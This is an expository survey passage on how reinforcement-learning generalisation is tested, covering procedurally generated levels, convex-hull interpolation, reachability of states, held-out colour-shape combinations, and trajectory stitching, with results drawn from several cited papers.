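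## Where the test cases lie relative to training

A tester who varies the friction of the floor must also choose which friction values to test. The test floors could be new draws from the range used in training, or slicker than anything in that range. They could also be ordinary floors, but with the robot carrying a heavier mug than it has ever carried across them.

### New levels from the same generator

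The mildest test draws the training and test contexts from the same distribution, so it measures in-distribution generalisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced a platform game for this purpose, CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A seed determines each level. Agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, except for one that got a new level in every episode, and all were tested on other levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, and the experiment was repeated five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and by a deeper one.

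| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, test | Deeper, training | Deeper, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks had a generalisation gap of about 33 percentage points. By 16,000 levels the gap was under 2 points for both, but about a third of the three-layer network's reduction came from a drop in its training score. A mediocre policy can therefore have a small gap. The number of levels needed to close the gap depended on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes.

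*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set of levels was large enough, which is unusual in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this rise to easier levels acting as a curriculum for harder ones.

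*Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes training on 200 levels for 25 million steps as common practice, but this protocol is for Procgen's easy setting. For the hard setting, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels and usually train for 200 million steps. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear at about that size, so improvements can be measured. These results come from the algorithms and networks of 2018 and 2019. Larger networks already did better on new levels in both papers, so 10,000 levels is not a fixed requirement.

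Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues shows that good performance on a fixed set of levels can be misleading. The agents played levels in one unchanging order, moving to the next level only after completing the current one, much as in an Atari game. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

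Whether Procgen's standard test counts as in-distribution depends on the definition. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) calls a setting out-of-distribution if the training and test distributions have different *supports*, meaning different sets of contexts with non-zero probability. Read literally, this makes Procgen an out-of-distribution test, because training uses 200 seeds and testing uses all possible seeds. The usual view counts the test as in-distribution because the same generator produces the training and test levels. The support definition suits the paper's own problem, in which the agent trains in a single context with one value of, say, friction. For generated levels the usual view is more informative, because under the support definition every test would be out-of-distribution when the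 training set is finite. In-distribution tests can still be hard, since a sample of ten levels may miss whole kinds of obstacle that the generator often produces.

### What a seed leaves out

With an environment that accepts only a seed, the designer can choose how many contexts to use for training and very little else. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols on this basis:

- The agent trains on a single level and faces the full distribution at test time. Kirk and colleagues found no example of this among purely seed-generated environments, probably because it is so hard.
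- The agent trains on a small set of levels, small enough to overfit, and again faces the full distribution. Procgen works this way.
- The agent trains on the full distribution except for some held-out seeds, which form the test set. Researchers commonly use this protocol in environments that were not built to study generalisation, such as those based on the dungeon game NetHack.

The third protocol checks for little more than memorisation. Kirk and colleagues still recommend it as the default for all of reinforcement learning, because the older practice of testing in the training environment does not check for memorisation.

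None of the three can establish what *kind* of generalisation a policy has achieved, because seeds have no useful order. Level 201 is no more similar to level 200 than to level 5,000. It may have a wider pit than any training level, a new arrangement of a familiar pit and a familiar monster, or nothing important that is new. The average score mixes all these cases. CoinRun's generator does have meaningful settings: it draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then uses it to choose the number of sections and the frequency of obstacles. But a tester who only picks seeds cannot hold out the hardest levels or request a particular combination. That would require labelling the generated levels or modifying the generator.

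New levels also cannot test whether an agent relies on a property that every level shares. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent could score highly on new levels either by seeking the coin or by simply running right. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine the two approaches, using a generator for variety and giving the experimenter direct control over the factors to be studied.

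### Friction and gravity

When a designer can set factors such as friction and gravity directly, the training contexts form a shape that can be plotted. In Kirk and colleagues' example, some training episodes have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the others have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. On a graph of friction against gravity, these contexts form two sides of a square that meet at (1, 1). The policy never trains with friction and gravity both below 1.

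Kirk and colleagues use the term *combinatorial interpolation* for test contexts that recombine familiar values, but they define it in two ways. In one definition, the context lies outside the training set but inside its *convex hull*. This is the smallest region that contains the training points and every straight line between them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. In the other, each factor takes a value that occurred in training, but the values never occurred together.

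For two sides of a square, the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). A context with friction $f$ and gravity $g$, neither above 1, lies inside it when

$$f + g \ge 1.5$$

The second definition covers the whole square, which is the product of the two ranges. The two definitions give different answers for much of it:

| Friction, gravity | Both values occurred in training | Inside the convex hull |
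|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 0.5, 0.9 | yes | no |
| 0.5, 0.5 | yes | no |
| 0.2, 0.5 | only gravity | no |
| 1.1, 1.5 | neither | no |

Kirk and colleagues give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) as examples of combinatorial interpolation, but neither point lies in the hull, so both would be extrapolation under the hull definition.

The disagreement grows with the number of factors. The triangle covers half of the square. If a designer varies $d$ factors one at a time in the same way, the hull fills only $1/d!$ of the box formed by the ranges. For five factors this is 1/120, so more than 99% of the recombinations of familiar values lie outside the hull. With factors that are either on or off, such as whether there is a rug, every combination is a corner of a cube, and a corner never lies inside the hull of the other corners. Every held-out combination would then count as extrapolation,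 and none as combinatorial interpolation. For unordered categories such as colours, Kirk and colleagues count only the values that occurred in training, rather than applying the geometric hull.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose training uses only friction values from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.9 to 1. A friction of 0.75 lies inside the hull, although the policy has never trained with it. This is interpolation along one factor, without recombination.

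"Combinatorial interpolation" is therefore too ambiguous to report on its own. It is clearer to use "combinatorial generalisation" for unseen combinations of values that each occurred in training, "extrapolation" for values outside the training range, and to state separately whether a numerical context lies in the hull. Publishing the coordinates is best, because readers can then calculate how far each test context is from training. The contexts (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) both test combinatorial generalisation, but the nearest training context is 0.1 away from the first and 0.5 away from the second. Experiments on held-out combinations, covered in the next section, can differ just as much in their distance from training.

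Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by expected difficulty, based on reasoning rather than measurement. They expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve a categorical factor, then values beyond the range of an ordered factor, and finally categories absent from training, such as a new colour. They also expect difficulty to rise with the number of factors that are new at once, and to fall if training covers a wider range. For example, a policy that trained with friction and gravity varying together would have a better chance at (0.5, 0.5), because it could learn that the two are independent. They see no reason to expect standard methods to succeed on values far outside the training range without some prior knowledge or adaptation during the episode.

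### The answer depends on the coordinates

Whether a test case lies inside or outside the training range depends on what the tester measures, even when the numbers are exact. On a level floor, the friction that slows a sliding mug is proportional to the friction coefficient times gravity. In the training contexts above, this product runs from 0.5 to 1. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, half the lowest training value. A policy that pushes mugs across the floor therefore has to extrapolate in the quantity that matters for pushing, although each setting is familiar from training.

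Changing the scale can also move a context across the boundary, even though the floor and the robot stay the same. Friction 0.7 with gravity 0.75 lies outside the hull, because the sum is 1.45. If the tester plots the logarithms of both factors instead, the condition for being in the hull becomes $fg \ge 0.5$, and the same context lies inside, because the product is 0.525.

For observations with many dimensions, the hull stops being useful altogether. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a known theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 0 if

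$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 1 if $N$ is larger than that. The theorem concerns the limit of large $d$, but it gives an idea of the scale. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. The new point comes from exactly the same distribution as the old ones, so there is no distribution shift here, yet it almost certainly counts as extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation and explains that in high dimensions most of the volume lies near the boundary.

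Data that vary in only a few underlying ways, as images might, can still have this problem. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data in which a single number determined each point, so that the data formed a bent curve. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve. That dimension is 50 for a curve that bends through 50 dimensions.

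Balestriero and colleagues also examined photographs from the ImageNet collection, using a million training images and 100,000 test images. They described each image by a few randomly chosen outputs of a neural network trained on that collection. With 10 outputs, 90% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images, but with 30 outputs only 1% did. With 30 random linear combinations of the pixels instead, the figure was 22%. The photographs were the same in each case, so the differences came entirely from the representation. They conclude that lying inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalise, since image networks perform well regardless.

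Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He found that most test samples lay inside the hull of the training set in the last hidden layer of typical networks, so those networks were interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' definition. However, he also found that the hull was not the relevant criterion, because measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better. The two papers therefore agree that the hull should not be used to predict performance.

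A Procgen frame has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. With so many dimensions, frames from new levels will almost certainly lie outside the convex hull of the training frames, even though the levels come from the same generator. The new levels are still in-distribution, because that term refers to how the designer chose the contexts and not to the geometry of the numbers the tester records. Checking whether test cases lie inside the hull can be informative for two or three physical factors, but it is almost useless for raw images.

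For physical factors, distance also has some theoretical support. Chapman and colleagues study an agent that trains in one context $c_0$ and also receives the rates at which the dynamics and rewards change with the context, which they use to construct approximate experience for nearby contexts. If the environment varies smoothly enough, the resulting error in the value of each action, for a given policy, is at most proportional to $\lVert c - c_0 \rVert^2$. Doubling the distance from the training context quadruples the error that the bound allows. The agent must observe the context, and somebody must know or estimate the rates of change, which is realistic for a simulated pendulum but much less so for a cluttered kitchen. Smoothness also fails wherever a small change has a sudden effect, such as when a slight increase in weight makes a mug too heavy to lift.

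### States the agent could have reached

A context describes how an episode is set up, but a policy can meet unfamiliar states even in a familiar context. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides an environment's states into three groups for a given trained policy. *On-policy* states are those the policy reaches from the training starting states with more than some small probability. *Off-policy* states are those that some other policy could reach but this one does not. *Unreachable* states are valid under the environment's rules, but no policy can reach them from the training starting states. If the mug-fetching robot always goes left around the sofa, the floor to the right of the sofa is off-policy. A room with the sofa against the opposite wall is unreachable, because the robot cannot move furniture.

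Witty and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with an agent that stores a separate value for every square of a small grid. With enough exploration, the agent could visit all the off-policy squares during training and learn the right action in each. It would then pass any test on off-policy states without being able to generalise. An evaluator without the training logs cannot rule this out. Unreachable states avoid the problem because the agent cannot have visited them.

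They applied the idea to Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by tracing line segments on a board while avoiding five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. To produce off-policy states, they started the agent from positions that human players had reached, handed it a game that another trained agent had begun, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. For unreachable states, they wrote a version of the game that let them change the board before play began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment, marked one to four segments as already traced, or started the player somewhere new.

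In one example, starting with a single segment already traced cut the agent's reward roughly tenfold, even though it had less of the board left to complete. The worst failures came from traced segments and new starting positions. The agent mostly stood still and often lost without tracing a single segment. It overestimated its future reward in both off-policy and unreachable states, but the errors were larger and the games shorter in the unreachable ones. The changed states where it did worst were also the furthest from the training states in the network's last layer, which fits Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about closeness.

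Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each altered game to see how much reward was available. Four of these agents got between 74% and 94% of the original agent's reward in the unaltered game, so those changes left the game quite playable. The agent trained with enemies removed got only 14%, so a low score by the original agent in that condition is weak evidence about generalisation. Of the remedies they tried, starting each training episode with 50 random actions was the most effective. It almost doubled the reward from human starting positions and in all the unreachable conditions.

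Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the same distinction in a grid of four rooms connected by doorways, where an agent has to reach a goal square. The doorways and the goal stay fixed throughout an episode, so two starting states are reachable from one another only if they have the same doorways and goal. The agent trained on 40 starting states. The reachable test states differ from training states only in the agent's position and direction, while the unreachable ones also have a doorway arrangement that did not appear in training.

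A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will by definition get a perfect score on the reachable test. That test measures how much of the training environment the agent has mastered, including parts it never needs in training. Weltevrede and colleagues varied how long the agent kept exploring and stored all its experience for later training. Longer exploration barely affected the training return, but the policy became optimal in more of the reachable states and did better on the reachable test. The policy also did better with the new doorways, which the argument about optimal policies does not explain.

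These unreachable tests were still in-distribution, because one generator produced both the training and the test rooms. Witty and colleagues call performance on unreachable states "extrapolation" and performance on off-policy states "interpolation", and these names invite confusion with values outside or inside a training range. Reachability and distribution shift are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

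| | Same distribution as training | Changed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Reachable** | Four rooms: new starting square, familiar doorways and goal | Amidar: the agent takes over from a human player |
| **Unreachable** | Four rooms: new doorways | Amidar: some segments already traced at the start |

A new Procgen level is usually the same kind of test case as the new doorways, because the agent could not have reached it from its training levels, but the same generator produced it.

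*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) examines why practice in irrelevant parts of familiar rooms should help in new rooms. The experiment used a tiny cross-shaped world with the goal in the centre and four training contexts. In each context the agent started at the end of a different arm, against a different background colour. An agent that went straight to the goal saw each colour with only one correct move, so the colour predicted the move perfectly. A standard agent solved all four training contexts but failed when the background was white. Agents that had also trained at the ends of the other arms, in every colour, could no longer rely on the colour and did much better with white. Like altered copies of the training data, the extra states train the network to ignore an irrelevant feature.

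However, more exploration can make a DQN's value estimates less accurate. A DQN learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of what happens next, and after an exploratory move, that next step may be one it has hardly ever tried. In the four-room grid, adding random moves to the training data slightly improved performance in unreachable contexts but made the value estimates less accurate. The 2024 paper therefore proposes Explore-Go, a method in which each training episode begins with a stretch of exploration of random length. The agent learns only from what follows, as if the episode had started there. Trained on 200 contexts and tested on 200 unreachable ones, agents with Explore-Go did better than the standard versions. They also did better than a method that explored more of the environment but had less accurate value estimates.

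Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and that most of their tasks consist of reaching a particular state. An earlier preprint, *Explore-Go* (2024), also tested the method on Procgen, where it seemed to help in some games but not others.

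## New combinations of familiar parts

Fetching a blue bowl after training on blue mugs and red bowls requires *combinatorial generalisation*. If a context consists of factor values $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a test context calls for it when each value occurred in training but the combination did not:

$$p_{\text{train}}(z_i) > 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad p_{\text{train}}(z_1, \dots, z_n) = 0$$

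Extra exploration cannot supply the missing pair, since no action turns a blue mug into a blue bowl.

*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser condition, under which a value is familiar if it occurred in any position. Under this condition, all the parts of "put the tray on the mug" are familiar to a robot that has only put mugs on trays. Under the stricter condition, with one factor for the object on top and another for the object underneath, a tray on top is a new value. The stricter condition seems better for robots, since the robot in this example has never lifted a tray.

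### Recombination and length

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) recounts Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 example of systematicity, which swaps the two roles in "John loves Mary" to give "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn also discussed *productivity*, the capacity to understand and produce ever longer sentences from a finite stock of words. They rested more of their argument on systematicity because no real speaker produces sentences of unlimited length, so productivity requires an idealisation.

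Fetching a blue bowl tests the robot's recombination, while fetching five objects in one trip, after training on trips with two, tests its productivity. A policy that can hold only two items in memory could pass the first test and fail the second. If a five-object errand also includes the robot's first blue bowl, a failure could come from the errand's length or from the new combination, so a tester should vary the two separately.

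### Ten colours and ten shapes

Suppose the robot must learn the right grip force for toys in ten shapes, painted in ten colours, and some paints are more slippery than others. There are 100 pairs of shape and colour. One designer holds out ten pairs, in which each shape and each colour appears once, and trains the robot on the other 90. Another designer trains it on one colour in all ten shapes and one shape in all ten colours. These two sets share one pair, so the robot trains on 19 pairs and 81 remain unseen. Both designs fit the definition of a combinatorial test.

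They give the learner very different evidence that the two factors are independent. If paint and shape contribute separately, the force for colour $i$ and shape $j$ is

$$f(i,j) = a_i + b_j$$

This rule has 19 free numbers, ten for the colours and ten for the shapes, less one because adding a constant to every $a_i$ and subtracting it from every $b_j$ changes nothing. The row and the column provide just enough data to fit it, and the prediction for any unseen pair is $f(i,1) + f(1,j) - f(1,1)$. But the rule would fit any 19 forces perfectly, including forces from a world in which paint and shape interact. With 90 pairs, 71 are left to check the rule. A learner trained on the row and column can succeed only if it is already biased towards treating the factors separately.

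Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to quantify such splits. They count *atoms*, the elementary parts, and *compounds*, the ways in which parts occur together, and then compare their frequencies in training and testing. For training frequencies $p_k$ and test frequencies $q_k$, the divergence is

$$D_\alpha = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

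The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are the same and 1 when training and testing have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the low value for compounds, whether a compound occurred in training matters much more than how often. For example, a compound that makes up 10% of the test set but only 0.1% of the training set still adds 63% as much to the measured similarity as it would with equal frequencies. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would add 10% as much. They look for splits with an atom divergence near 0 and a high compound divergence, so that the parts are equally familiar and only their arrangement is new. When they trained networks to turn questions into database queries, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose.

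This works well for long instructions, which contain many overlapping compounds. "Put the red mug on the blue tray" contains a red mug, a blue tray and a mug on a tray, and perhaps only one is new. On the colour and shape grid, each case has a single compound, so compound divergence is 1 whenever all the test pairs are new. The table compares four designs, assuming all pairs within a set are equally common.

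| Pairs in training | Training pairs | Test pairs | Shapes seen with each tested colour | Pairs left to check the additive rule | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but one per colour and shape | 90 | 10 | 9 | 71 | 0 | 1 |
| All but a five-by-five block | 75 | 25 | 5 | 56 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Two shapes per colour, linked in a ring | 20 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One row and one column | 19 | 81 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |

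Atom divergence shows that the row and column are lopsided, with one colour and one shape dominating training. But the design with 20 training pairs has the same two divergences as the design with 90, although it leaves one pair for checking the rule instead of 71. The divergences measure how much the test set differs from the training set, and readers also need to know how many partners each tested value had in training.

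### Held-out pairs in simulated rooms

The main early experiments with agents date from 2019 to 2023, and most used small networks trained from scratch. They are useful mainly for their designs, because the experimenters knew exactly which combinations an agent had seen in training.

Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated 3D room, where it saw through a first-person camera and received written instructions such as "find a toothbrush". It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, which meant holding the right object above half a metre for two seconds, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. In a second experiment, the agent learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then placed the remaining objects correctly more than 90% of the time.

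In both experiments the agent had already handled or at least found the test objects, and only the pairing of verb and object was new. Hill and colleagues caution that lifting in this simulator does not depend on an object's shape. The agent therefore had to connect a familiar word with a familiar routine, whereas a real gripper might have needed a new grasp.

The number of training examples made a large difference in tests of negation. The agent learned positive instructions such as "find a box" for every object, but negated ones such as find something that is "not a box" for only some objects. The room contained two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

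| Objects negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With six objects, the agent was perfect in training but worse than chance on new negations, because it tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects. Such a list would work as well as real negation in training, but not when an instruction negated an object that was not in training.

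For colours and shapes, they held out a block of combinations (second row of the table of designs). They split the colours and the shapes into two groups each, and never trained the agent on instructions that paired a colour from the second group with a shape from the second group. Each episode offered two objects, and the wrong one sometimes shared the target's colour and sometimes its shape, so the agent could not rely on either word alone. The agent got 97% of the new pairs right in a 3D room and 91% in a flat grid world, but the difference was not statistically significant with five agents in each condition.

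The setting mattered more when agents had practised an action on only a few objects. Agents trained to put three objects on the bed were tested on seven others that they had only lifted. They succeeded 63% of the time in the 3D room and 40% in a grid world seen from above, though success in the grid world rose to 60% when the view scrolled to keep the agent at its centre. Being able to act also helped. A classifier that used one still image to classify the target as on the left or right scored 80% on new colour and shape pairs, while an agent with nearly the same network, which could walk around and look, scored 100%. Hill and colleagues compare the agent's many views of each object to data augmentation.

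*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes a much larger experiment with a much narrower gap in the training data. The group had recorded about 610,000 episodes in which one person gave another an instruction or asked a question in a simulated playroom. They chose one combination at random, orange ducks, and removed all 23,000 episodes in which an orange duck was present, whether or not anybody mentioned it. The remaining episodes still included other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The group trained an agent to imitate the behaviour in these episodes, then asked it to lift an orange duck from among ducks of other colours, or to name the colour of an orange duck. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the episodes.

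Removing every episode with an orange duck in view holds out the pair more strictly than removing only the instructions that mention it. But the agent still had plenty of evidence about orange things and about ducks, as in the first row of the table of designs. The group tested only this pair, though they expected others to behave similarly.

Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, used that first design on a smaller scale. Of the 25 possible pairs of five colours and five shapes, they used 20 for training and held out five for testing, one for each colour and shape. The agent had to walk to the object named in the instruction, such as a red sphere, and avoid three others. Their criterion was an average reward of at least 9 out of 10 over 100 episodes. The agents met it on the training pairs after about 67,000 episodes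 and on the held-out pairs after about 95,000. Anyone testing them between those two points would have found that they met the criterion only on the training pairs.

Lin and colleagues also trained agents first on single-word instructions, such as "red" or "sphere". These agents then needed 600 further episodes for the training pairs and 5,500 for the held-out pairs, which the paper describes as speed-ups of 100 and 20 times. These speed-ups exclude the 168,000 episodes of single-word training. With those included, the agents took about 174,000 episodes to reach the criterion on held-out pairs, nearly twice as many as agents trained on pairs from the start.

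Single-word training did help when the target was a pair of shapes, as in "red sphere cylinder". Agents with this training earned an average reward of 5.5 on unfamiliar combinations, while agents trained for the same total number of episodes on colour and shape pairs alone earned −23. The network received the three-word instruction in the same number of inputs as before, with two shapes switched on instead of one, so this may not be a test of productivity despite the extra word. Each condition also had only three agents.

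### Mixed traffic and mixed armies

In all these tests, the new combination was in a single object or instruction. Duan and colleagues studied combinations of several agents acting at the same time. In a simulated roundabout, the learner drives a car among four other vehicles, which were all cars or all bicycles during training and a mixture of the two in the test. The cars travel about six times as fast as the bicycles.

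Their method uses a *diffusion model*, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, to produce a plan of future states and actions. The model learns by imitating successful drives and receives the list of vehicle types through a separate input at each step. In mixed traffic it crashed 20 times, compared with 36 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning and 38 for ordinary behaviour cloning. A cloned policy with as many parameters as the diffusion model crashed 37 times, so the improvement did not come from size alone. These counts cover only mixed traffic, so they do not show how much the change in traffic worsened each method's performance.

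The results for the strategy game StarCraft include both conditions. Duan and colleagues trained on teams of a single unit type and tested on mixed teams. One set of teams used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and in the other the diffusion model took over one of the units. The entries are percentages of games won, for the version of the diffusion model that Duan and colleagues favour.

| Team size | MAPPO, single type | MAPPO, mixed | With diffusion, single type | With diffusion, mixed |
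|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 64 | 44 | 63 | 41 |
| 3 against 3 | 63 | 42 | 61 | 49 |
| 5 against 5 | 58 | 26 | 58 | 30 |

The diffusion model helped with three units, made little difference with five and did not help with two. For five units, the paper reports a 23% relative improvement, using a slightly different version of the model that won 32% of its games. That is six percentage points more than MAPPO, with standard errors of four to five points. Duan and colleagues explain the result for two units by saying that MAPPO's performance did not drop drastically because so few combinations exist, but it fell by 20 points, almost the same as with three units.

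They also removed the separate input for unit types. With three units, the model without this input won 40% of games with single-type teams and 28% with mixed ones, while the full model won 61% and 49%. The input raised the win rate for both kinds of team, but in this comparison it did not reduce the 12-point drop from single-type teams to new, mixed combinations.

### Joining pieces of recorded paths

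Duan and colleagues distinguish combinations within a moment, such as a tree to avoid and a pedestrian to wait for, from combinations over time, called *trajectory stitching*. Suppose some recordings show a robot going from the hall past the sofa to the window, and others show it going from the bedroom past the sofa to the table. No recording shows the robot going from the hall to the table, but the first set includes the route from the hall to the sofa, and the second includes the route from the sofa to the table.

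Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, list three meanings of "stitching" in reinforcement learning: finding a short route that is rare in the data, improving on the policy that collected the data, and finding a path between two states that never occur in the same recording. They study the last of these and show that it is a form of combinatorial generalisation, in which the current state $s$ and the goal $g$ both appear in the data, but only in other pairings.

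A popular way to learn from recordings is to treat the problem as supervised learning. The designer picks a state $s$ from a recording, the action $a$ taken there and a state $g$ from later in the *same* recording, then trains the policy to treat $a$ as the right action for reaching $g$ from $s$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,g)}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s, g)\big]$$

The pair (hall, table) never occurs in this training set, so the training loss does not constrain what the policy does in the hall when the goal is the table. More recordings of the same two routes would not add the pair, however many were made. The usual guarantees of supervised learning cover new examples from the training distribution, in which this pair has probability zero.

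The problem is easy to miss because the distribution of states looks unchanged. Suppose somebody clones all the recordings without giving the policy a goal. If both routes are equally common, then when the clone reaches the sofa, it turns towards the window half the time and towards the table the other half, wherever it started. According to a classical result that Ghugare and colleagues cite, such a clone visits each state as often as the recordings do. But it sometimes goes from the hall to the table, so its pairs of earlier and later states differ from those in the recordings. Ghugare and colleagues measure combinatorial generalisation as the difference between a policy's performance on the clone's pairs and on the recorded pairs.

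Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the kind a DQN uses, avoids the gap because it updates the value of each action from the estimate for the next step:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

If the goal is the table, the learner uses the second set of recordings to assign a high value to turning at the sofa towards the table. Once the learner considers that turn as a possible next action, the update passes this value back to the hall through the first set, so no single recording has to cover the whole route.

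Ghugare and colleagues checked whether existing benchmarks tested stitching. The maze datasets in D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning, were meant to test it. However, most of the start and goal pairs in the test already occurred together in training, so good scores did not require stitching. The team therefore collected new data in the same mazes, with each data-collecting policy confined to its own region, and tested routes between regions. Two supervised methods, RvS and the Decision Transformer, performed poorly on these routes. Giving the Decision Transformer ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers had no effect.

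Their remedy was to change the goals in some training examples. They found a state near the original goal in another recording and replaced the goal with a later state from that recording. In the example, a journey from the hall to the sofa becomes a training example for going from the hall to the table. This change improved both methods on five of the six maze tasks. It depends on a usable measure of which states are close together, which is harder to find for camera images than for positions, although simple pixel distance helped on most of their image-based tasks.

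One of those tasks also shows how the label depends on the choice of factors. Two data-collecting policies each fetched one of two keys, for a return of 1, and the learner then had to fetch both, for a return of 2. This required it to recombine familiar behaviour, but the target return it was given as an instruction was outside the training range.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) later added stitching to supervised methods in another way. The learner estimates the probability of reaching the goal and looks for actions that make that probability high, without the step-by-step updates of TD learning. The problem that Ghugare and colleagues identified is therefore a weakness of plain imitation of recorded outcomes, and supervised learning can overcome it with additions.

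Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether TD learning is responsible for stitching. In a realistic environment, two paths almost never pass through exactly the same state. For example, a fly's paths through a room hardly ever cross. A learner can therefore join two paths only if its network treats similar states alike. That ability comes from the network, so other training methods can in principle benefit from it too.

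They tested this in a grid world where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to target positions. In one task, the agent moved all the boxes from one quarter of the grid to an adjacent quarter during training, and had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. In another, some boxes were already in place during training, but none were in the test. The second task partly tests productivity, because the agent has to move more boxes than it did in training.

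Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the total return that followed an action, also achieved some stitching. TD methods did slightly better, but network size made a much larger difference than the choice of method. Moving several boxes to the opposite quarter remained difficult, and performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, even with TD learning.

Ghugare and colleagues gained nothing from adding layers to a policy that imitated actions from fixed recordings. Bortkiewicz and colleagues did benefit from a larger network, but theirs estimated values in agents that collected their own experience, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Size probably helps if the training objective gives the network something to generalise from, though neither paper tests this directly.

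### When the parts interact

All these experiments depend on somebody's choice of factors, and the most serious objection to them is that real factors interact. In the grip-force example, a general rule would be

$$f(i,j) = a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to one paint on one shape. If a pair is absent from training, the other pairs determine its $c_{ij}$ only if the interactions follow some pattern. A failure on that pair may mean that the policy cannot recombine what it knows, or that the pair required something it had no way to know.

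Interactions between familiar parts can also require behaviour that none of the parts contained. A robot may have learned to carry a full mug across a level floor and an empty one up the stairs. To carry a full mug upstairs, it must hold the mug level while its body tilts, which neither task required. Friction and gravity also interact, through their product. In the mixed roundabout, a fast car can catch up with a slow bicycle, an encounter that neither kind of training traffic included. Bortkiewicz and colleagues point out a similar problem for the box-moving agent. It may leave some boxes in the middle quarter and carry another ahead, creating an arrangement it never saw in training. A low score can then reflect poor stitching, trouble in unfamiliar states, or both.

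Combinatorial tests are still useful despite this objection, but it limits what their results show. If an agent can lift new objects in a task where shape makes no difference, that is good evidence that it can connect familiar words with familiar routines, but weak evidence that a robot could grasp an unfamiliar pairing of handle and weight. Failure in mixed traffic is also weak evidence against systematicity until someone shows that the skills from single-type traffic would have been enough.

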